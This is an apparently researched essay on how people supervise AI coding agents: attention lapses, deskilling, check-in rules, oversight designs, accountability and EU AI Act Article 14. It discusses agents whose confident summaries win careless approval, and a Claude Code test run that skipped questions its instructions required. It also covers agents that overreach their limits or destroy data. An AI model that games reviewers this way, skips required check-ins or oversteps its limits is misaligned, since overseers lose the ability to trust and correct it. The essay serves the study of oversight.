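The evidence for lapses of attention is more direct, and the effect is much faster. In Anthropic's trial of approval prompts, testers refused fewer of the planted dangerous commands as a session went on. They are unlikely to have forgotten in one session that deleting a database is dangerous, so the decline suggests that their attention lapsed.

AI can make people less willing to try, as well as less attentive. In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had AI help with the first 12 of a series of problems. When the help stopped, they solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had it. Part of the gap may have come from weak participants who passed the screening questions only because the AI answered for them, a flaw the researchers addressed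 in a second experiment. But the extra skipping suggests that some people had stopped trying, which would look like lost ability if only the scores were considered.

Inattention is less worrying for employers than a loss of skill, because attention can recover after a break or a warning. But it weakens supervision right away, rather than after years of decline. Over time, it could also lead to a loss of skill, because a reviewer who stops thinking about the code also stops practising.

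### From tired approval to training data

The last premise of Mitchell and colleagues' argument concerns the use of people's approvals in training. Suppose a tired programmer accepts every change that comes with a confident summary, and the agent's developer counts each acceptance as a success. Training on those records would favour confident summaries, whether or not the code was right. The next version of the agent would then be harder to supervise, and its users would approve even more carelessly. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval as a stand-in for correct work.

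There is evidence for parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them more, and Anthropic's internal measure of success already depends partly on whether a user had to make corrections. But no experiment has shown that careless approvals changed how an agent behaves, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop only "potential". They also say developers are shifting towards training on feedback from AI systems. This would weaken the loop because user feedback would have less influence, including attentive users' objections as well as tired users' approvals.

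### Does the loss matter?

One objection is that people don't need to keep every skill a machine takes over. Shen and Tamkin accept this to some extent. They left code-writing out of their quiz, partly because an AI query or web search can easily correct syntax errors. But the skills they did test, such as debugging and reading code, are the ones a person needs to check an agent's work. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an economic model, explores a case in which basic knowledge and advanced expertise keep their value while AI replaces the skills in between. That would be a problem for people starting a career, because experts usually spend years at the intermediate level first.

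The objection could extend even to the skill of checking code, which may also lose value. Automated checks already catch many more of the obviously dangerous commands than people do, but they can't supply a programmer's unwritten knowledge of the shop. A programmer can keep that knowledge without being able to write any Trio, but may lose it by no longer working closely with the shop's code.

Agents might also free people for harder decisions. A programmer who doesn't have to find out why a shop's total is off by a cent has more time to work out how the shop should charge tax. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of effort into writing specifications, breaking up tasks and questioning plans, all of which is practice at design. But Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and some of the interviews support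 this. One developer had a "very surface level" understanding of agent-written code, and even changing a font size took a long time. Employers can also fill the freed time with more agents to supervise, so it may not go into judgement.

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do, which suggests that supervision doesn't simply make people passive. But the figures don't measure whether these users interrupt at the right moment.

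Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is harder than adapting to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Adapting to agents is harder, but some developers have already done so in one sensible way, by checking prototypes lightly and live systems line by line.

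### What would settle it

A decisive study would follow the same people for at least a year and regularly test them without the agent. A company could introduce agents team by team in random order and compare the teams that have them with those still waiting. This would separate the effect of the agents from ordinary gains in experience, which the Norwegian trial couldn't do. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each person works both with and without AI. Such a trial would need a long gap between the two periods, because any lasting loss of skill from working with AI would otherwise carry over into the period without it.

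Researchers could distinguish lost skill from lapsed attention by planting faults in an agent's code and warning reviewers about only some of them. Suppose reviewers at first find 60 percent of the faults without a warning and 80 percent with one, and a year later find 40 and 75 percent. The 5-point fall with a warning would suggest some loss of skill, while most of the 20-point fall without one would be due to lapsed attention. Newcomers have no earlier skill to lose, so researchers would need to compare them with newcomers who trained without agents.

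The study would also have to measure what people might gain. Experts who didn't know which teams had agents could rate each team's plans and design decisions, and researchers could test how well developers knew their own codebase. The planted faults should include many that automated checks miss. If developers with agents got worse only at finding faults that automated checks would catch anyway, and their plans improved, the loss would be acceptable. If they also found fewer of the faults that the checks miss, and planned no better, Bainbridge's argument would hold for agents too.

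## Which designs keep human judgement in the decision?

Companies can't wait for a year-long study before deciding how people will supervise agents. Each of the many available designs helps with a particular failure. For example, an agent can ask the programmer a question at the right moment instead of guessing, but this doesn't help if the programmer answers without thinking. Researchers have tested some of these designs with people, while others exist only as prototypes or recommendations.

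### When an agent should ask

Asking the user a question takes up their time but can save an agent from a wrong guess. Horvitz (1999) worked out how software could make this trade-off in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. The test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

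Horvitz gave each possible outcome a value, such as a low one for opening the calendar when the user didn't want it. The program picks the option with the highest expected value. This produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

A coding agent already has a task, so it mostly chooses between asking and carrying on. Horvitz's approach then reduces to asking if p × L > c, where p is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, L is the loss if the agent acts on a wrong assumption, and c is the loss from interrupting the user.

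Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance the shop's agent has assumed the wrong rounding rule, and that fixing the mistake would take 60 minutes. If the agent carries on without asking, the expected repair time is 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes. Answering a question would take the programmer 3 minutes, so the agent should ask.

The rule assumes that asking always prevents the error. If the person's answer prevents it only with probability q, asking takes c minutes and saves q × p × L on average, so it is worthwhile only if q × p × L > c. In Anthropic's trial of approval prompts, testers refused 13.6 percent of the planted dangerous commands. If q is similar, at 0.14, the question saves 0.14 × 6 = 0.84 minutes on average but takes 3. Asking would be worthwhile only if q were above 0.5.

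The formula also shows how extra questions can backfire. If they make people less attentive, q falls for every question, including the important ones.

Interrupting someone who is concentrating on other work is more disruptive, so Horvitz let c vary with the user's attention. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email, because the user needed time to read it. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. A coding agent could similarly finish everything that doesn't depend on the rounding rule and ask about the rule once the programmer is free.

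The hardest number to estimate is p. An agent that doesn't notice it is making an assumption will treat p as zero and never ask. Feng and colleagues list a version of this as an open problem: how an agent can reliably detect that a decision depends on the user's preferences. In a judgement call, neither answer is wrong, so p has to mean the chance that the person would have chosen differently. L also has to include effects on other people, such as the shop's customers, which are hard to express in minutes of a programmer's time.

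### Checks during a long task

In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, searched through the steps for the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers built a model that places checks where this cycle should take the least time. In a five-step example where the agent is less reliable early on, a user who has verified the first step checks again after the second, third and final steps.

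Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average task time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent made its mistake early and by 2 percent when it did so in the middle, but they made the task 4.5 percent slower when the mistake came late.

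This is good evidence that checking only at the end wastes time, at least with unreliable agents. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed for each step, an agent would finish only about a third of tasks without a mistake. They also assumed that anyone who checks will notice an error (q = 1). That may have been nearly true in the experiment, where six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, but people check less carefully when mistakes are rare.

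The model also depends on a clear distinction between correct actions and mistakes. In the earlier sessions, people had trouble saying whether an agent had made a mistake when it booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. A schedule based on error rates wouldn't stop for that choice, even though many travellers would want to make it themselves.

### Agreeing a plan, reviewing the result or approving a step

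A plan lets the user settle a judgement call before any work depends on it. Many Claude Code users engage with this stage, since they rejected 39 percent of plans. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, some developers got more out of planning by having the agent interview them until nothing was unclear. Others asked two models for rival plans and looked for disagreements. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the expected behaviour, the files the agent could edit and what it must not touch.

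A contract guards against overreach, while an interview or a rival plan can expose a choice that the user hadn't noticed. If two models planned the shop's repair and picked different rounding rules, the programmer would see that they had to choose one. But two copies of the same model might pick the same rule, and the programmer might not realize there was a choice.

Developers said that careful planning meant less correction later, but nobody measured this. In the experiment where people edited agents' plans, some of them spoiled plans that were already good. Planning also takes time, and it can't cover choices that come up only once the work has begun.

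Reviewing the result can catch those later choices if the reviewer can see them. Programmers usually review a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55 percent of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes spread over many files. *Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that shows in pictures how an agent's edit has changed the structure of a codebase, and recommends showing them when a developer is evaluating a change rather than all the time. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues asked the agent for a diagram of how data moves through a large change.

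A diagram like this helps a reviewer find their way around, but an agent that draws its own diagram can leave out the important part. The diagram also wouldn't show which way the shop rounded its tax.

Reviewers might find more problems in an agent's code if they can also see its log. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) tested this with a record of the agent's intermediate decisions, failed attempts and tests, using 339 pieces of agent-written code and 882 review comments that a good reviewer should make. Four ways of presenting or using the record each added 4 to 7 percentage points to the share of those comments that reviewers made, compared with the diff alone.

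However, the reviewers were AI agents. A person would find a long log much harder to read, and even the AI reviewers sometimes needed more time. For a judgement call, a log could still contain something the diff never does, such as a note that the agent considered rounding each item separately and decided against it.

Asking people to approve single steps works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo, because people then have a reason to read the request. Wu and colleagues suggest that a prompt should preview which files or resources an action will change. They found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive or destructive action without a close look. This may be because a diff gives developers something concrete to examine, or because careful developers are more likely both to inspect diffs and to check requests closely. Wu and colleagues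 leave it to future studies to test whether previews improve decisions or only increase confidence.

### An agent that learns when to ask

Developers want different amounts of control, so *Hedwig* presents a prototype coding agent that learns each developer's preferences. Its designers surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and ten about security weaknesses. Most still didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

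Hedwig uses ordinary software outside the language model to enforce hard limits, such as never editing a particular folder. It gives the language model softer guidance, such as reusing existing code where possible, when that guidance is relevant to the task. For everything else, a statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has refused similar actions.

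In the demonstration, actions with a score above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig listed them for the developer to inspect afterwards. It stopped to request approval only for actions below 0.20. Each approval or refusal adjusts the scoring, so after the developer approves five changes to one file, Hedwig is less likely to request approval for changes to that file.

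The language model can also initiate a question. In the demonstration, it paused before adding a feature so the developer could choose between a design that matched the existing code and a simpler one that didn't. Hedwig stored the answer and did not repeat the question in the next session. This is close to what the shop's programmer needs. Storing answers also means fewer interruptions for the developer, though a stored answer can become out of date.

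Hedwig's designers tested it with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real ones. They trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions for each developer and compared it with Claude Code on two small tasks. Claude Code received the same preferences as written instructions. Another AI model judged which of the 11 edits each developer would want to be asked about, and picked four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one.

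| | Cautious: necessary questions asked | Cautious: unnecessary questions | Permissive: unnecessary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written preferences | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code skipped two questions that its instructions explicitly required, while Hedwig asked the permissive developer four unwanted questions. Each version ran only once, so these counts illustrate a trade-off but don't show which system is better. In a separate training exercise, by the paper's definitions, Hedwig became more likely to approve risky kinds of change after training on the cautious developer's decisions, and less likely after training on the permissive developer's. Either the definitions contain an error or the scoring learned the developers' preferences backwards.

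A bigger problem is that an approval isn't always a sign of trust. If a tired developer accepts everything, Hedwig may learn to ask less just when the developer has stopped paying attention. The design offers some protection by recording how carefully the developer reviews changes, keeping some checks even for trusted users, and letting developers withdraw trust from one kind of change. Only a study with real users could show whether these protections are enough.

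### Limits, logs and undo

Of the 175 answers that Wu and colleagues received about what would earn agents more autonomy, 66 percent asked for more reliable work. But 59 percent asked for at least one of three other things that would help even when an agent makes mistakes:

- Observable agents (35 percent): the agent shows what it is doing and why, for example in "a persistent, reviewable action log".
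- Bounded agents (34 percent): the user limits what the agent can access, change or do without permission.
- Reversible agents (19 percent): the user can contain or undo the damage when something goes wrong.

The rule for when to ask helps explain why these features make delegation easier. If the programmer can reverse a wrong rounding rule in 10 minutes instead of 60, the expected loss falls from 6 minutes to 1, and the agent no longer needs to interrupt. Limits also reduce L, because an agent that can't reach the shop's old invoices can't change them. Unlike approval prompts, limits work when nobody is paying attention.

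Undoing a change is less dependable, because someone has to notice it first. A log can help, but only if someone reads it. Just 20 percent of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions, although 53 percent restricted what agents could access. Restoring a saved copy also doesn't refund tax that customers have already paid.

With these features, someone has to set limits in advance, and strict limits block useful work as well as harmful work. The survey records only what people said they wanted, so it can't show whether they would delegate more or make better decisions if they got it. The answers also depended on the question. Of the 90 developers who answered both questions, 32 percent mentioned limits when asked about conditions for granting more autonomy, but only 12 percent did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Many may feel they would need limits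 before delegating more, but not miss them every day.

Limiting what an agent can do and being able to undo its work mostly protect people from damage. These measures don't by themselves give anyone a say in the agent's decisions. An agent that stays inside its limits, keeps a full log and saves every file can still choose a rounding rule without asking anyone.

### Making the other option visible

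A person can consider a question carefully and still hear only one side of it, as the analysts in the coin-flip trial usually did. One possible remedy is to ask for the person's view before showing them the agent's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis serve the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021 and found that such features reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating.

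That research studied individual decisions on which an AI gave a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on AI-written plans, which are closer to what agents produce. In the study, 214 people evaluated plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

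People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the what-if question, and did not find the task more demanding. However, they did not do significantly better than people with no prompt. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, they judged plans less accurately than people with no prompt. The two analyses point in opposite directions, so they can't establish that the assumptions prompt helps, although Ghosh and colleagues recommend it. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so users' impressions may be a poor way to choose between designs.

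Designers could have an agent record its recommendation before it sees the person's answer and reveal it only after the person has answered, so that the agent doesn't just agree with them. But someone who has no view yet will only guess, so they need some information about the options before they answer.

Another design, called evaluative AI, has the AI system make the best case for each option and leave the choice to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual approach of recommending one answer and defending it. For example, a system that examines a skin growth would rule out unlikely conditions, then list the evidence for and against each remaining one.

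In the shop, the agent could tell the programmer that rounding the tax on each item makes the tax lines on a receipt add up to the total tax, while rounding once for the whole basket brings the total tax closer to exactly 5 percent. The programmer can read this in a few seconds and see how each choice affects customers. But the agent still decides which options to list, so it could leave out one the programmer would have preferred.

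*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares this balanced approach with one in which the AI gives only the points against the user's preferred answer. Giving only the opposing points should better counter an agent's tendency to agree, but it could also lead people to abandon good decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares five designs, including a plain recommendation and a design that gives evidence but no recommendation, among 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a text. It measures people's ability to detect the theme separately from their general readiness to say yes, which is useful because two designs can produce the same accuracy while one of them pushes people towards a particular answer.

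A third possibility is for the agent to mark its decision points, the places where it chose between defensible options. It could list them in the plan or at the top of its final report. This would help with choices that nobody knew were being made. A short list takes little effort to review, though a long one would soon become another stream of prompts. The agent can only mark the choices it recognises. A second agent could search the log for others, but the evidence that logs help AI reviewers concerns faults in the code, not judgement calls.

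No published experiment appears to have tested whether these designs reduce an agent's influence on experts' judgement calls. Researchers could test this fairly easily by repeating the coin-flip trial, giving half of the analysts a balanced case for each option, and seeing whether the agent's leaning still determined most of their choices.

### Training, rotation and planted errors

Better prompts and logs can't keep a supervisor alert or practised. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to design agents around the needs of the people who oversee them, and employers to organise work so that those people can oversee well. Some of their interface proposals resemble designs already described, such as recording the user's view first and requiring explicit verification before consequential actions. They also suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and present all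 the related changes together. This would give the reviewer more context than single commands do, but the reviewer would find mistakes later.

Proposals for the workplace include regular practice without AI, so that people keep the skills they need to judge an agent's output. Training would teach them which errors to expect and how to tell when their attention is fading. Employers would also require breaks, divide long periods of oversight among several people, and rotate staff between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI.

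Rotating supervisors between tasks could relieve boredom, but it could also leave a project with a supervisor who doesn't know it well. Alternating between assisted and unassisted work on the same project would avoid this and give people practice. But it would be slower, which an employer who bought agents to save time may not want. Breaks could help a tired reviewer, but not one who would misunderstand the request even when rested.

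Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or get more training. The company could also use the results to estimate q. If a team caught 6 of 20 planted errors, q would be about 0.3 for errors of that kind, and the company could stop asking questions that aren't worth the interruption at that value of q. But a team that catches planted bugs may still miss judgement calls, which are much harder to plant because neither option is wrong.

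They suggest monitoring other signs of inattention, such as review times that stay the same as the work gets more complex. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to evaluate staff. People may also adapt to whatever the company measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the window open for a while before pressing accept.

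Incentives may matter as much as any of this. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop output targets that discourage careful checking, and to choose overseers who don't benefit from approving the work. The second is hard to do in programming, where the person who checks an agent's code is often the one who needs it finished. They didn't test these proposals, which come from a position paper and draw on earlier research into automation.

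### How much testing each design has had

| Design | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Scheduled checks during a task | 48 people with simulated agents: faster on average |
| Letting users edit an agent's plan | 248 people with an early agent: helped on some tasks, did harm on others |
| Prompts that make users question a plan | 214 people with fixed plans, not working agents: unclear result |
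| Giving reviewers the agent's log | AI reviewers found more problems; no test with people |
| Autonomy that adapts to the user | Hedwig prototype, tested with invented developers |
| Limits, logs and undo | In use, and developers ask for them; effect on people's decisions untested |
| Person's view first, a case for each option, marked decision points | Some tests with simpler AI advice; none found for agents and judgement calls |
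| Practice without AI, rotation, training | Only proposed for people who oversee agents |

### One task, from plan to sending

Suppose the manager of the online shop asks an agent to find customers who have stopped buying and email each of them a $10 voucher. Before it starts, the manager gives it access to the order history but not to payment details. The agent can draft emails but can't send them.

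The agent returns a one-page plan with one decision marked: how long a customer must have been away to count as having stopped buying. Six months would cover 4,000 people, who probably still remember the shop, but some would have come back without a voucher. Twelve months would cover only 1,500 and waste fewer vouchers, but more of them may have found another shop. The agent has already saved its recommendation but doesn't show it until the manager has chosen. The manager picks twelve months, sees that the agent preferred six, reads its reasons and keeps to twelve.

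While working, the agent finds 40 people who seem to have two accounts each and has to guess whether to merge them. If the guess has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and correcting it before sending would take 10 minutes, the expected loss is 1 minute. Asking a question would take 3 minutes, so the agent carries on and notes the guess in its log. It then finds that 60 customers on the list have open complaints. A cheerful voucher email might annoy them and can't be unsent, so the agent should ask about them even though the plan didn't mention this case. The rest of the work doesn't depend on the answer, so the agent saves the question for the review.

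In one sitting, the manager reviews the complaints question, the agent's guesses, and a sample of 30 customers with the reason each is on the list. A colleague has planted two people in the sample who ordered last week. If the manager misses them, the colleague reviews the sample too. Either way, the colleague takes both names out before anything goes to customers.

The manager then lets the agent send 100 emails and waits a day before releasing the rest. If the voucher code doesn't work, only 100 people will have received it instead of 1,500. Every few months, someone in the shop draws up a short list like this without the agent, to stay familiar with the customers and their orders.

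This might take the manager half an hour, which is reasonable for a first campaign but too long for one that runs every week. After a few rounds, the manager could save the twelve-month limit and the answer about complaints as standing instructions, and repeat only the sample check and the trial batch each time. The manager would need to review those instructions whenever the shop's customers or products changed.

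## Should a person always have the final decision?

In the voucher example, the shop's manager checked and approved the list before any email went out, which was a sensible precaution for a first campaign. A law or company policy could require a person's decision every time, however good the agent's record. Even without such a rule, the manager could limit what the agent can do or switch it off, so the dispute is about whether a person must also decide each case.

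Suppose an agent ranks 200 applicants for a job at the shop. Some people would say the manager must choose whom to hire, even if the agent ranks applicants at least as well as the manager would.

### Four reasons to require a human decision

**Someone must be answerable.** If the agent wrongly rejects a good applicant, somebody has to explain why, put it right and accept any penalty. An agent can't be penalised like a person because it has no job or money to lose. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of who gets the blame when automated systems fail, agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold machines to account in the same way. But the person who answers for a decision needn't be the one who makes it. A restaurant owner answers for food poisoning without tasting every dish, and the shop's owner could likewise answer for the agent's ranking.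 However, an owner who never looks at the decisions will have little to tell an applicant who asks for reasons.

**The people affected are owed a decision by a person.** *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research in which people thought algorithms' decisions less fair than human ones and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. A fixed rule also can't allow for circumstances that nobody foresaw, such as the medical emergencies behind some of the bankruptcies in Lee and colleagues' loan cases. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but thinks individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context.

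Applicants may mainly want reasons and a chance to challenge the result, which a person could provide on appeal. However, Green points out that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, and that many of them lack the means or knowledge to use the process. But a recruiter who accepts the agent's ranking without reading the applications also gives applicants little.

**No test can check values.** The shop might prefer an experienced applicant who wants higher pay or a beginner it would have to train. Neither choice is wrong, so the agent's accuracy is no reason to let it choose. The manager could state a preference in advance, as the programmer could with the rounding rule, and the agent would then only apply it. This works until two preferences conflict unexpectedly.

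**When many companies use the same model, they can all repeat its errors.** Suppose recruiters at five companies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five companies instead use one model with the same 10 percent error rate, and it always treats her application the same way, the chance is 10 percent. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but an applicant whom the shared model wrongly rejects is shut out of all five companies.

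Real recruiters share prejudices, so the actual difference would be smaller. Correcting one model is also much easier than retraining thousands of recruiters, though somebody has to notice the error first. Requiring a human decision restores variety only if the recruiters think independently, but the analysts in the coin-flip trial mostly followed their agent.

### People who catch less than a machine

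The simplest objection is that requiring a person to decide may not improve anything. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands that an automated check caught, and Green found similar problems in government. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overruled an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in detention. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

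The police trusted a poor system too much, while the judges departed from advice in ways that probably made their decisions worse, so telling people to overrule the machine more often would not work in general. According to Green, explaining how an algorithm works has not reliably helped either, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Some people do oversee algorithms more effectively. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

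People often reply with the example of a false alarm from the Cold War. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how US computers in 1980 wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

A single disaster of that size could outweigh many small improvements from automation, so average accuracy isn't all that matters. But the officers could consult a second source of evidence, while a programmer who approves a one-line command usually sees only what the agent displays. The example supports giving people independent information and the authority to stop a system, which is much more demanding than asking them to press a button.

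### Who takes the blame

Requiring a person to make the final decision could also hide who or what really decided. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the person.

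One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because their other readings were misleading. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

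Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover control. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it the computer controls. Elish writes that pilots now share control with the automation, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

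In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may bear some blame. But her job was to sit through hours of uneventful driving and then react within seconds, which people do badly.

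Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often the wrong person gets blamed, and it doesn't always happen. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer. The operators had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already spent months looking for the cause when the press reported the accidents.

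Something similar could happen in the shop. The agent asks to run a setup script, the programmer approves, and the script wipes the customer database. The log lists the programmer's name beside the approval, but it doesn't record that the prompt showed only one line of a long script, or that the manager had told everyone to work twice as fast.

This is an argument against giving people responsibility without control. It doesn't justify removing them from the decision, because removing the programmer wouldn't by itself make the agent's developer more accountable. An employer could instead give the programmer enough time and information to refuse the agent's work, and accept the blame when it fails to provide them. A programmer who had that time and information but approved the work without reading it would deserve some of the criticism.

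### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, some relied on an official's discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for, so the policies do harm. They reassure the public that flawed systems are safe, and they let the agencies and companies responsible for those systems blame the people overseeing them.

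In a 2016 Wisconsin case, a defendant named Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. The state's Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but allowed it because judges kept their discretion. It upheld his sentence partly on the ground that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a tool can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, so if the court was unwilling to let it do that, it should have excluded the score.

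Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the software companies also blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detectives, because they chose to put such a system into use.

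How often people disagree with a system is a poor test for empty oversight, though some regulators use it. Most of the commands that Claude Code asks about are harmless, so refusing more of them at random would raise the disagreement rate without protecting anyone. Green advises agencies to improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction.

Green proposes that an agency write a public justification before using an algorithm. The justification would cover whether using the algorithm crosses any ethical red lines, how much discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is for decisions with those stakes. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show in experiments that they can. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

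The answers about discretion and trustworthiness suggest who should decide:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

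This is better than assuming that a signature makes a system safe, but it is harder to apply to agents than to the tools Green was mostly writing about, which produce one kind of prediction, such as a risk score. An agent fixing the shop's test makes decisions from both columns within a few minutes, and the agency or company might not know which decisions it made until afterwards. Developers also update their models often, so an experiment could be out of date by the time anyone approved its results. For judgement calls, experimenters couldn't just count errors, and would need something like the coin-flip trial.

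A private company has no obvious equivalent of public review, but it could run a smaller version of the test. For example, before relying on its recruiters to check an agent's rankings, it could plant some bad rankings and see how many the recruiters catch. Until then, weak oversight may still be better than none, and Green doesn't recommend simply letting algorithms run without people.

### What European law requires

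Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current text on its *Article 14* page, based on the official version of 27 July 2026. The wording has not changed since the EU adopted the Act, according to a second *Article 14* page that compares its text with the EU's legal database.

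Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amount of oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Mitchell and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on oversight, list what the Act expects overseers to be able to do:

- Watch for signs that something is wrong.
- Stay alert to automation bias and overreliance.
- Interpret the system's output.
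- Intervene in its operation.
- Disregard, override or reverse what it produces.

Article 14 therefore requires more than a person's presence. A recruiter who can see the agent's ranking but can't change it, or can't tell what it is based on, would not be enough. But the article doesn't generally require a person to make each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

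The law is less clear about whether oversight has to work in practice. Article 14 mostly concerns what the system enables people to do. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that a separate provision, Article 26(2), requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules contain little about whether people can realistically comply. A regulator could still decide that a system nobody can oversee in practice fails Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee it, and technical standards may eventually make the test more precise.

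High-risk work systems include those that companies use to recruit staff, evaluate them, or decide on promotion and dismissal. They also include systems that allocate tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. The classification depends on how a system is used, so an agent would generally be high-risk when ranking the shop's job applicants, but not when fixing the code that handles tax. Most of the coding decisions discussed so far therefore fall outside Article 14.

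None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The dates now in force, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, are:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment | 2 December 2027 |
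| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU said the delay was mainly because technical standards and the national bodies that will enforce the rules were late. The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that people working with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The change was meant to reduce the burden on smaller companies, but it is strange if the law will depend on capable overseers.

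### The case against full autonomy, and Anthropic's compromise

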